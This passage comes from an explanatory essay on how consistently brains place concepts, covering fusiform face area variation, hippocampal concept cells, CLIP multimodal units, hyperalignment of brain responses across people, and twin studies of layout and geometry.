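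The face areas of some pairs of people are much farther apart than the typical 12 mm. *A studyforrest extension, retinotopic mapping and localization of higher visual areas* lists the locations of face areas in individual participants. The centres of the right face area in participants 15 and 17 are 32 mm apart. In participants 5 and 16, they are less than 8 mm apart, at (39.4, −48.4, −21.7) and (40.4, −50.7, −14.5) in template coordinates, in millimetres.

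One reason may be that "the" face area is usually two areas. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, outlined the regions by hand in 1,053 people. Every hemisphere had at least one, and 95% had two, one behind the other. Their peaks were 2.27 cm apart on average, measured along the cortex. In 69% of hemispheres a gap separated them, and the cortex there responded more to bodies than to faces. The rear area was also thinner than the front one and contained more myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, so the division does not depend only on where the researchers drew the outlines.

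Zhen and colleagues treated the two areas as one region because their scans rarely separated them. If the rear area has the higher peak in one person and the front area does in another, the "face area" appears to have moved by two centimetres even though neither area has moved. This probably explains some of the measured variation. The finding of a face area in every hemisphere also calls for caution, because Chen and colleagues used a lenient threshold and knew from the folds where to look.

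### Why researchers locate it afresh each time

Neuroscientists can find a category region in an individual person with a functional localiser, a short scan that contrasts two kinds of input, such as faces and objects. They can then measure how that region responds to something new. *Divide and Conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) compares this method to studying the Gulf Stream. The current's course shifts with the seasons, so oceanographers first find it by water temperature instead of sailing to a fixed longitude and latitude.

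The single best voxel from the Beijing study would fall outside the face area in the right hemisphere in 36% of people. Averaging over the group blurs the area with its neighbours and makes it look less selective than it is. Individual differences in location also matter in monkeys, whose visual cortex has several "face patches". *Inferotemporal face patches are histo-architectonically distinct* compares the tissue of different face patches and reports larger differences when the researchers located the patches in each animal than when they used an atlas.

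However, localisers can make the face area's position look more consistent across people than it is. In *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity*, researchers who found several face clusters on the fusiform gyrus labelled the middle one closest to the usual coordinates as the face area. This rule is sensible for studying the region's function, but it partly guarantees that the region is found in the usual place. Evidence about position has to come from studies that report everything they find, such as the one by Chen and colleagues.

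On the scale from the first section, the face area reaches the second level, "same region". It lies on the same fold in nearly everyone and has similar neighbours, but its exact location varies from person to person. A normal position also does not guarantee normal function. *Gyral crowns contribute to the cortical infrastructure of human face processing* compares 22 people who have always had great difficulty recognising faces with 25 who have not, and finds no difference in how the two fusiform face areas are arranged.

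### Places, bodies and words

Researchers have found similar regions for a few other categories. The parahippocampal place area, closer to the middle of the brain's underside, responds to scenes. Kanwisher reports that it responds as strongly to an empty room as to a furnished one, and that it also responds to scenes built of Lego. Its response therefore seems to depend on the layout of the space, not the objects in it. The extrastriate body area, on the side of the brain, responds to both photographs of hands and stick figures.

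The visual word form area lies beside the face area, usually in the left hemisphere, and responds to written words and strings of letters. How strongly it responds depends on what a person has learned. Chris Baker and colleagues showed in 2007 that the region responded more strongly to Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew than in people who didn't.

Researchers have found an area of visual cortex for places but none for chairs or most other categories, so what is true of faces may not be true of concepts in general.

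### Faces can be read elsewhere too

In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues challenged the idea that a category's representation is confined to its region. They showed six people faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures, and split each person's data into two halves. From each half, they computed a pattern for each category, which was a list of response strengths with one entry per voxel. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half resembled the pattern for shoes in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for chairs. Of these comparisons, 96% were correct.

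They then removed the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories in question, and the accuracy barely fell. To see how this is possible, take two voxels that both respond most strongly to houses. If they respond to faces with strengths of 3 and 2, and to cats with 2 and 3, neither is a face voxel, but together they distinguish faces from cats. Patterns inside the regions that responded most to a single category also distinguished the other categories. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap. On this view, a face corresponds to a pattern over several centimetres of cortex, and the face area is only the part where the pattern is strongest. (Haxby's group later developed hyperalignment, a way to match such patterns between people with different layouts.)

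The experiment shows that information about faces can be read outside the face area, but not that the brain uses it there. Electrical stimulation is a better test of use. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the visual cortex of 24 patients. Small regions of the fusiform gyrus and a neighbouring fold produced a particular electrical response to faces but not to cars or butterflies. When the researchers stimulated the same region, the patients often briefly could not name familiar faces. This might have been a problem with recalling names rather than with seeing faces, but in 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a patient who saw faces distort when his fusiform face areas were stimulated, while other objects changed little.

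Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion, but less precisely. According to Halgren (1999), the lesions that selectively impair recognition of familiar faces usually include the rear part of the fusiform gyrus. Lesions rarely follow the borders of one region, so they cannot show that damage to the face area alone causes the impairment. Kanwisher cites more specific evidence for bodies, from experiments in which magnetic pulses over the body area impaired the perception of bodies but not of faces or objects.

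The stimulation results are strong evidence that the face area contributes more to seeing faces than its surroundings do. Shoes and chairs may well still depend on distributed patterns, as Haxby and colleagues argued. Each of the other places with weaker face signals has been stimulated in only a few people while they looked at faces, so we can't conclude that those signals are useless.

### Why the regions lie where they do

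The visual word form area is the best starting point because natural selection has not had time to produce a region for reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Something that exists for other reasons must therefore cause the area to develop in much the same place in different readers.

Zeynep Saygin and colleagues tested in 2016 whether the connections of visual cortex predict where the word area will develop. They scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, they used diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the direction in which water moves along them, to measure how strongly each spot of visual cortex connects to other parts of the brain. These connections predicted where each child's word area would be at eight, but responses to pictures and letters at five did not.

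So the connections existed before the word area, and they predicted its location in individual children, not just in the average child. The study doesn't prove that they caused the area to form where it did, since some other property of the tissue could explain both. But if they did, that would help explain why the area is usually on the left, where most people's language regions also lie.

Another account explains the locations of the category regions by where images fall on the retina. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the early visual areas, and this order continues, more coarsely, into the cortex where the category regions lie. Around 2001, Ifat Levy, Uri Hasson and colleagues found that faces activate the parts of this cortex linked to the centre of gaze, while buildings activate the parts linked to the edges of the visual field. People look straight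 at faces and words because they need the detail, whereas a scene fills the whole field of view. Repeated looking could therefore train a different part of the cortex for each category.

This account predicts that a new category should also get a consistent place in the brain if people look at it in a consistent way. In 2019, Jesse Gomez and colleagues tested this with adults who had spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon on handheld screens. Pokémon characters activated a consistent location in the players' brains, and that location fitted the way the tiny figures had appeared in the center of their view. An experiment with monkeys supports the general idea of a pre-existing layout. In 2014, Krishna Srihasam and colleagues trained seven young monkeys intensively on three sets of shapes. Each set acquired its own region, in a similar location in every monkey, even though they had learned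 the sets in different orders. Where images fall on the retina can't fully explain the layout, though, because people look directly at both faces and words, yet the face area is usually larger in the right hemisphere and the word area in the left.

Connections and a retinal map may not be enough to produce a face region if an animal never sees faces. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, by having their keepers wear masks. In 2017 they reported that these monkeys had no face patches, although they had regions for other categories and normal retinal maps. Unlike monkeys raised normally, they also showed no tendency to look at faces. The researchers argue that face patches develop in a consistent place because animals look at faces often from early in life, and that this activity shapes a map they already have.

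Researchers disagree about where the tendency to look at faces comes from. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* describes a strong bias towards faces in human newborns and attributes it to structures below the cortex, which would train the cortex by making the infant look at faces. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys kept from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. This result contradicts the later finding on where deprived monkeys look, but not the finding that they lack face patches, since Sugita tested behaviour.

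Findings in people born blind seem at first to contradict those in monkeys. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned congenitally blind people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced selective responses on the outer side of the fusiform gyrus, about where the face area lies in sighted people. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports activity in the left face area when early blind people heard faces converted into sound.

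The blind participants had never looked straight at a face, so looking cannot be necessary for face responses in this location. But they had met people and could know faces by touch, so the results do not show whether a person needs some experience of faces. The results do favour long-range connections as an influence on the location, which is the explanation Murty and colleagues prefer. This explanation is less opposed to the retinal-map account than it seems, because a retinal map also consists of connections, and much of it forms before the eyes open. Such a map could still have helped set the location in the blind participants.

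Genes evidently affect how the face areas respond and connect to the rest of the brain. Chen and colleagues compared 121 pairs of identical twins with 75 pairs of fraternal twins, point by point across the face areas. Identical twins had more similar patterns of face responses and connections, but they were not significantly more alike in cortical thickness or myelin. Genes could act on the wiring, or on how much a child looks at faces, so the study doesn't show that there is a gene for the position of the face area.

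An older dispute is about what experience trains the fusiform face area to do. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, argues that the area responds to faces because of perceptual expertise, since nearly everyone is an expert at telling faces apart. The main test uses Greebles, invented objects that people practise distinguishing. An increased response after practice is hard to interpret because Greebles look somewhat like faces, as the title of *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* suggests. Kanwisher holds that the evidence rules out the expertise account. Expertise could explain what the area responds to, but not by itself why the area is on the fusiform gyrus.

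Human brains share much of their structure before a child learns to recognise anything. They have the same major folds and two hemispheres. Long fibre bundles link particular parts of visual cortex to particular regions elsewhere, and signals from the eyes preserve the spatial layout of the retina. This shared structure could guide the region for a category to the same neighbourhood of cortex in each person, while its exact position and size vary by a centimetre or more. The hidden units of a standard artificial network have no such neighbourhoods, but when researchers arrange the units on a sheet, the network can develop face regions.

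## Single cells that respond to one person or thing, and their counterparts in CLIP

An fMRI scan shows only the combined activity of the millions of cells in a region such as the face area. To learn what one cell responds to, researchers have to place an electrode beside it. They can do this in a living person only when surgeons need electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. The best-known recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, an area on the inner side of each temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. Some cells there, which researchers call concept cells, respond to one person in photographs, drawings and even writing.

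### Recordings from eight patients

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in positions chosen only to find where the seizures started. Fine wires at the tips picked up the spikes (electrical impulses) of nearby cells.

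Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and landmark buildings, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers noted which pictures made any cell respond. In a second session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight views of the people and things in those pictures, each view six times for one second at a time. The patients pressed a key to indicate whether a picture contained a human face.

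Over 21 sessions, the wires picked up 993 separate signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that could not be told apart. The researchers counted a response to a picture only if the typical number of spikes was at least two and exceeded the resting level by five standard deviations. By this strict rule, 132 signals responded to at least one picture. On average, each responded to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of about 89.

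Of the 132 signals, 51 responded to the same person or thing across different pictures. The researchers measured how well the number of spikes separated, for example, all the pictures of one actress from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. To qualify, a signal's score had to beat those of 99 randomly chosen sets with the same number of pictures. The median score among the 51 was 0.94. Thirty-eight responded to individual people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to particular foods.

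The cell that made the study famous was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired an average of about five spikes in response to the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly any for other famous faces, unknown faces, buildings or animals. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which would be surprising if the cell simply signaled that she was present.

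A cell in another patient's right hippocampus responded to the actress Halle Berry. It fired for photographs and a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry", but not for pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. A face and a written name share almost no visual features, so the cell can't have been responding to a shape.

This argument applies to only a few of the cells, however. Although the researchers showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, only eight of the 132 signals responded to both a person or thing and its name. For the others, visual resemblance is harder to rule out. In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed that some cells in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to visual features that several faces share. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that Cao's study showed each picture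 only once and used a weak threshold, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the responses came after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but a threshold of two standard deviations is much easier to pass by chance than one of five.

People don't seem to need these cells to recognise what they see. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. A researcher can tell from these cells' activity who is in a picture, but the brain probably uses them to remember the person.

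### Why one cell per concept is not enough

Around 1969, the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students a made-up story about a surgeon who cures a man of his obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responds to her. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells". The term came to mean a single cell that stands for a single concept, although Lettvin's surgeon had to remove several thousand cells. Most neuroscientists mentioned the idea only to reject it. *The Value of Failure in Science* describes how popular reports revived it after the discovery of the Aniston and Berry cells.

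Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that each cell responds to only one person or thing. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The researchers could also test only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to. Kreiman, who worked on the study, later calculated that there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels, and he describes the discovery of the Aniston cell as fortuitous. If each cell responded to only one subject among everything a person knows, researchers would be very unlikely to find that subject in half an hour.

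Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, quantified this last argument using 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. In an average session, they recorded about 42 signals and showed 88 pictures. If we treat each signal as one cell, that gives 42 × 88 = 3,696 pairings of a cell with a picture. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion cells. If each concept had a single cell, we would expect 3,696 ÷ 1,000,000,000 responses per session, or one response in about 270,000 sessions. The researchers found an average of 7.9 responsive signals per session.

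The number of responses is also too high for each cell to respond to only one thing, even if a great many cells respond to the same thing. An adult can recognise an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000, the expected number of responses would be 3,696 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.37 per session, which is about a twentieth of the actual number.

To estimate the real figure, Waydo and colleagues looked for the fraction *a* of all the things a person knows to which a cell responds. For a grandmother cell, *a* would be one divided by the number of things. They began by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

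p(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ (1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

and C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For a cell that ignores all of 100 pictures, the mean of this curve is 1/102, or about 1%, even if the true value is far lower. One cell is therefore not very informative, so the researchers combined all the cells in a session and averaged the resulting curves over the 34 sessions. The mean was 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value probably lies between 0.2% and 1%.

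At 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the billion cells, and each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of the things the person can recognise. These figures could be too high. The patients knew many of the people and places in the pictures, and familiar things may activate more cells. Researchers also miss the many cells that never fire during a recording. A four-wire electrode in the hippocampus has 120 to 140 cells within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five of them. The figures could also be too low, though probably by less, because some recorded cells may do something unrelated to recognition. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive cells, the estimate rose to 0.9%.

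Cells also differ in ways the average doesn't show. If every cell had the same value of 0.54%, about 16 cells should have responded in a typical session, but only half that many did. Yet the number of pictures that produced a response, 16.4, was close to the predicted 17.9. Fewer cells than expected must therefore have accounted for most of the responses, and a few extremely selective cells could exist alongside them.

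Waydo and colleagues also suggest that the cells may represent only recent or familiar things, perhaps a few hundred at a time. Each cell could then respond to just one or a few of them, though each thing would still activate millions of cells. So there is stronger evidence that many cells respond to each concept than that each cell responds to dozens of concepts.

### Neighbouring cells respond to unrelated things

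Although each concept has millions of cells, it could still have a place if those cells lay together, or if cells for related concepts were neighbours. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested whether cells are arranged in either of these ways.

The researchers first looked at cells that responded to more than one picture. In 24 sessions, patients rated how strongly they associated 10 to 15 of the pictures with one another. One cell responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of them. Pairs of pictures that both activated this cell had an average association score of 0.89, compared with 0.12 for pairs in which only one did. For a larger sample of 49 patients, the researchers estimated associations from how often two names occurred together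 on the web. Again, things that activated the same cell tended to be related. A cell that responded to one thing had about a 4% chance of also responding to something closely associated with it, and about a 1% chance of responding to something barely associated with it.

The other concepts a cell responds to are therefore not random. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast. Another cell responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

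De Falco and colleagues then applied the same web-based score to neighbouring cells. On 72 electrodes, they had recorded at least two separate signals that each responded to something. If cells in the hippocampus and its surroundings were arranged by meaning, neighbouring signals should have responded to related things. But the pictures that activated neighbouring signals did not differ significantly in relatedness from other pairs of pictures. This result can't exclude a weak or very fine arrangement. But the score had detected associations within single cells, so it would probably have detected a strong one between neighbours.

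The parahippocampal cortex seems to be an exception within the medial temporal lobe. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that cells responding to scenes lie in clusters there, in the same part of the brain as the place area in the previous section. The hippocampus apparently has no such clusters. De Falco and colleagues argue that a scattered arrangement suits the hippocampus because memory has to link unrelated things, such as a person and the café where one met them. In an earlier experiment by Ison and colleagues, cells in the medial temporal lobe that responded to one picture began to respond to an unrelated second picture once the patient had learned to associate the two.

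Because concept cells are scattered this way, fMRI can't detect them. If 0.54% of the million cells in a voxel respond to Jennifer Aniston, that is about 5,400 cells. About the same number, though mostly different cells, would respond to the Sydney Opera House, so the two would look alike in the scan. A map like the one Huth and colleagues made from stories could therefore fail to show this organisation at all.

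If related concepts aren't neighbours in one person's hippocampus, then there is no arrangement of concepts there for another person to share. The Aniston cell was towards the back of the left hippocampus and the Berry cell towards the front of the right one, but these locations are little evidence of where the brain represents either actress, because surgeons placed the wires for medical reasons and presumably millions of other cells respond to each concept. Many of the concepts are also personal. Some cells responded to the patient's relatives, and one responded to two of the researchers running the experiments.

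These cells do occur in the same general region in different people. In the 2005 study, every part of the medial temporal lobe tested had some cells that responded to one person or thing across different pictures, from 5 of 22 responsive signals in the entorhinal cortex to 11 of 20 in the parahippocampal gyrus. A conference abstract published by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports similar cells in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, where the responses came earlier than in the hippocampus. This fits the second level of the scale from the first section, "same region", but only in a weak sense. The region is the same for Aniston, the Opera House and a spider, so knowing it doesn't help to find any one of them.

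### Word meanings that depend on the sentence

The responses of concept cells seem to change little with context, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that respond to spoken words change more with context. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded from 287 cells in a region of the left prefrontal cortex in 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. The patients listened to sentences during the recordings, about 130 each on average.

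The researchers sorted the words into nine categories by meaning, such as food, animals, actions and family, using word vectors much like those in the story study. Of the 287 cells, 48 responded differently to at least one category than to the rest. In the larger group of ten patients, 16 of the 19 selective cells did so for only one category. These categories are broad, so a "food" cell is much less specific than the Aniston cell. One region also contained cells for many different categories. The combined activity of the selective cells predicted the category of a new word correctly 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

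To test the influence of context, Jamali and colleagues played some of the patients the same words in random order. They measured selectivity on a scale from 0, for a cell that responds equally to all groups, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one. In nine cells, the average fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in the shuffled lists, although the cells fired about as much overall in both. A second set of recordings showed a smaller drop, from 0.39 to 0.29. The cells also distinguished words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", more sharply than words with related meanings, such as "son" and "dad", so they must have been responding to more than sound.

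The samples are small, and selectivity fell but did not disappear. But if a cell's response to "rose" depends on whether the sentence is about a flower or about someone standing up, the word has no fixed set of cells, even within one person. A researcher who maps words in isolation could get a different and weaker map than one who uses sentences.

### Units for Spider-Man and *Friends*

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that CLIP, a vision system from OpenAI, contains units similar to concept cells. CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, which learn from pictures and their captions. Training adjusts both until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. Some units in the picture network respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name.

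Their main example is unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, they show a unit from Inception v1, an older network trained to sort photographs into categories. That unit responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

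CLIP's counterpart resembles the Berry cell in responding the same way to a photograph, a drawing and a written name, which no simple visual feature can explain. CLIP probably learns to do this from the captions in its training data. A photograph and a drawing of Spider-Man are likely to have similar captions, so training rewards the network for treating them alike. People also learn that a face and a name belong together by encountering them together, though they learn it in a different way.

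Researchers know much more about what else activates the CLIP unit than about what else activates the brain cell. They can show a network millions of pictures, rank them by how strongly each activates a unit, and do the same for every other unit in the layer. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had about half an hour per session and fewer than a hundred pictures. When they write that a cell responded only to Aniston, they mean among the pictures the patient saw.

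Even with a network, however, the top-ranked pictures can be misleading, because they don't show what activates the unit more weakly. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people the pictures that activated a unit most and least, and asked them which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. They tested nine vision networks, including versions of CLIP, and people did no better with any of them than with Inception v1. Units like 244 may therefore be exceptions, and most units in CLIP may be no easier to describe than those in older networks.

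Unit 244 responds to real spiders as well as to Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues found no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston. The closest was a unit for *Friends*, which fires for her. CLIP could hardly have a separate unit for every person and thing mentioned in its training captions, because there are far more of them than the layer's few thousand units. The brain has vastly more cells, but Waydo and colleagues' estimate suggests that its cells also respond to more than one person or thing. In both systems, the things that activate the same cell or unit are often related. A patient's cell can reflect associations from that patient's own life, whereas a CLIP unit can reflect only what occurs in its training data.

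The Spider-Man unit's number, 244, is as arbitrary as any other hidden unit's, but its layer, near the end of the network, fits its abstract response. The hippocampus is arranged more like this than visual cortex is. Its cells have physical neighbours, unlike CLIP's units, but a cell's neighbours seem to be almost as poor a guide to what it responds to as units 243 and 245 are to what unit 244 responds to. A later section discusses whether a second training run would produce a Spider-Man unit at all.

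## The same information in different layouts across people

Neighbouring cells are more alike in most of the cortex than in the hippocampus, but it is hard to tell how much of this order people share at the scale of a few millimetres. When Haxby and colleagues used voxel patterns in 2001 to tell whether someone was looking at faces or shoes, they compared each person's patterns only with others from the same person. Another person's pattern for shoes can look different even after software has aligned both brains to the same template. The two people may represent shoes differently, or in the same way but with a different layout. In 2011, Haxby's group introduced hyperalignment, a way to test for a common representation behind the different layouts. Researchers look for a rotation that maps one person's whole set of patterns onto another's, rather than matching voxels one by one.

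### Rotating one person's responses onto another's

All participants watch the same film in the scanner. At each moment, a person's voxels give a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per voxel. Suppose that we measure only two voxels, and that the film shows a face, a dog and a car:

| | Person A | Person B | Person B after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | (10, 0) | (8, 6) | (10, 0) |
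| dog | (10, 5) | (5, 10) | (10, 5) |
| car | (5, 5) | (1, 7) | (5, 5) |

A decoder could try to identify what B is seeing by finding the closest of A's patterns. Without the rotation, it labels B's face pattern as a dog, because that pattern is 2.2 from A's dog pattern and 6.3 from A's face pattern. It also labels B's dog pattern as a car. It gets only the car right, which is no better than guessing.

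The rotation replaces B's voxel values v₁ and v₂ with 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ and −0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂. For the face, this gives 0.8·8 + 0.6·6 = 10 and −0.6·8 + 0.8·6 = 0, the same values as in A. The face and the dog are enough to determine the rotation, so the car tests whether the rotation also works for a pattern that wasn't used to find it. If B's brain had represented cars differently in relation to faces and dogs, B's rotated car pattern would not have matched A's.

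With more people, the rotations have to meet in a common space. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, write the task as finding the matrices Rᵢ that minimise

Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖

where Bᵢ holds person i's responses, with one row per moment and one column per voxel, and M is the average of all the rotated responses. M itself depends on the rotations, so the algorithm works in rounds. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the usual procedure. The algorithm rotates a second person's data onto those of an arbitrarily chosen first person and averages the two, then adds the remaining people one at a time. It then aligns everyone again to the average that results.

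A rotation leaves all distances between patterns unchanged. In both A and B, the face pattern is 5 from the dog pattern and 7.1 from the car pattern. But the rotation changes what individual voxels respond to. Voxel 1 responds equally to faces and dogs in A, but most to faces in B. Haxby and colleagues conclude that brains share the information, and that the response properties of particular spots are secondary. The axes of the common space are also arbitrary, like the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. On the scale from the first section, a successful rotation would show a matching subspace and the same geometry, without matching units.

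A rotation only approximately maps one person's brain activity onto another's. Haxby and colleagues report that predictions improve when the map is allowed to depart slightly from a pure rotation. This suggests that the distances between activity patterns differ slightly between people, though such a map may also just handle noise better.

In the 2011 experiment, the researchers worked out the rotation from one half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and tested it on the other half. A decoder had to recognise an 18-second stretch of the film from one person's brain activity by comparing it only with other people's responses. It succeeded about 70% of the time after hyperalignment and about a third of the time after anatomical alignment alone, while chance was below 1%. Anatomical alignment did much better than chance, so the layouts must be fairly similar to begin with, but much of the shared information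 becomes visible only when the voxels no longer have to match.

### How far information may travel

Mathematically, a rotation can mix the back of the brain with the front. To prevent this, researchers first align the brains anatomically and then calculate a separate rotation for each of many small, overlapping patches of cortex. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, for example, uses 20-millimetre patches. Larger patches can accommodate people whose layouts differ more, but they reveal less about where the information is. According to Haxby and colleagues, nobody had systematically examined which size is best. Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, call the balance between matching function and preserving anatomy the core issue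 for such methods. Their method builds the shape of the cortex into the alignment.

The patches overlap because the shared patterns often cross the borders of recognised areas. Haxby and colleagues infer that areas may matter less to how the cortex organises information than researchers had believed. This inference seems too strong for the face area, because stimulation there disturbs face perception so specifically.

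### Moving a language decoder

Alignment can also help decode language from brain activity. A language decoder normally needs many hours of recordings from the person it is meant for. In 2025, Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth trained decoders on some participants and used functional alignment to transfer them to others, without using the new participants' language data for training. The decoded text was related in meaning to what the new participants were hearing, even when the alignment was calculated from films without any language.

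A map fitted to two people's brain responses to films also carried over some of what they understood from speech, so the correspondence between them is not limited to the sounds or words of the stories. But the decoder recovered related meanings rather than the exact words, so the information they share may be fairly coarse.

### Layout and geometry compared region by region

Hyperalignment can make two brains look more alike for reasons unrelated to a common geometry. In *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2024) criticise many earlier studies for combining data from several people, which can improve predictions by itself, without comparing hyperalignment with a good anatomical method trained on the same data.

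For a fairer comparison of two alignment methods, the researchers used scans of 278 unrelated people in 139 pairs. One method stretched the cortex while keeping neighbouring points next to each other. The other applied hyperalignment within small regions. They trained both methods on scans taken at rest and tested them on responses to tasks. They also stopped the standard algorithm from turning every pattern by 180 degrees. That turn changes (10, 0) into (−10, 0), which preserves the distances between patterns but makes an active region look suppressed.

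Hyperalignment did better in the association cortex, which combines information from several senses and is far removed from direct input. Stretching did better in the visual cortex and in the strip that receives touch signals. Remixing the voxels in these regions disrupts their orderly maps of the retina and the skin. A rotation of 100 voxels also has 4,950 adjustable angles, far more than a smooth stretch needs, so it can more easily fit noise. Hyperalignment's weaker result in these regions therefore doesn't prove that the geometry differs between people.

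The conference abstract *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring layout and geometry separately, without first aligning the patterns by function. It compares 207 pairs of unrelated people on 23 brain responses to tasks such as moving, gambling and remembering, with each brain divided into 518 regions.

The researchers scored layout by the cosine similarity between the two people's response patterns in a region, which is 1 if the patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-voxel example, the score for the face is (10·8 + 0·6) ÷ (10·10) = 0.8, and the dog and the car have the same score. They scored geometry by calculating each person's 253 distances between pairs of the 23 patterns, then comparing the two sets of distances. The example would get a perfect geometry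 score, because rotation doesn't change the distances. Their distance measure gives less weight to noisy directions and uses separate portions of the data, so that noise alone does not make two patterns look different.

Layouts differed more across people in the association cortex than in the sensory cortex, while geometry was more similar in the association cortex. The researchers found the same contrast in an hour of resting data per person, using 25 brain networks in place of the tasks. The abstracts are less consistent about geometry. In *Deeper brain circuits are more self-organized* (2025), Petre and colleagues report that similarity in layout falls rapidly with distance from the senses, but similarity in geometry shows no such relation. It is therefore safer to conclude that geometry stays similar across people where layouts differ than that it becomes steadily more similar farther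 from the senses.

*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, the preprint that followed in 2026, covers 414 people, the number that 207 pairs would contain. It tests whether two people whose layouts differ more in a region also differ more in their geometry there. It reports that this was true only where the tissue strongly constrains the layout, as in the heavily myelinated areas for sensation and movement. Elsewhere, differences in layout predicted little about differences in geometry.

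In the association cortex, two people's maps can differ even when the regions distinguish the same tasks to about the same degree. This matters for studies that treat an unusual map as a sign of unusual processing. However, the 23 responses came from very different activities. Even if everyone's cortex separates gambling from finger movements in a similar way, people may differ in how their cortex separates "mother" from "sister".

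A brain whose layout is rotated relative to another's can work just as well only if the regions receiving its signals fit that layout. Elhage and colleagues could create this fit by hand in a transformer, but a brain would have to develop it through growth and learning, and the measurements do not show how it does so.

### What twins have in common

If people's layouts differ but their geometry agrees, layout and geometry could have different origins. Genes might influence where a function lies, while similar experiences might lead people to similar representations. Petre and colleagues tested this using brain scans of twins from the Human Connectome Project, a large imaging dataset.

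Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together. The standard model divides the variation in a trait into a part due to genes (a, the heritability), a part due to the environment that twins share (c), and a remainder. It predicts a correlation of a + c between identical twins and a/2 + c between fraternal twins.

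In the 2025 analysis, the heritability was 0.04 for layout (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.01 for geometry (−0.02 to 0.05). A heritability of 0.04 means that genes account for about 4% of the measured variation in layout, although Petre and colleagues call layout "highly heritable". If the shared environment has no effect, this value corresponds to correlations of 0.04 between identical twins and 0.02 between fraternal twins. There is good evidence that the heritability of layout is above zero, but weaker evidence that it is higher than that of geometry, since the two intervals overlap between 0.02 and 0.05.

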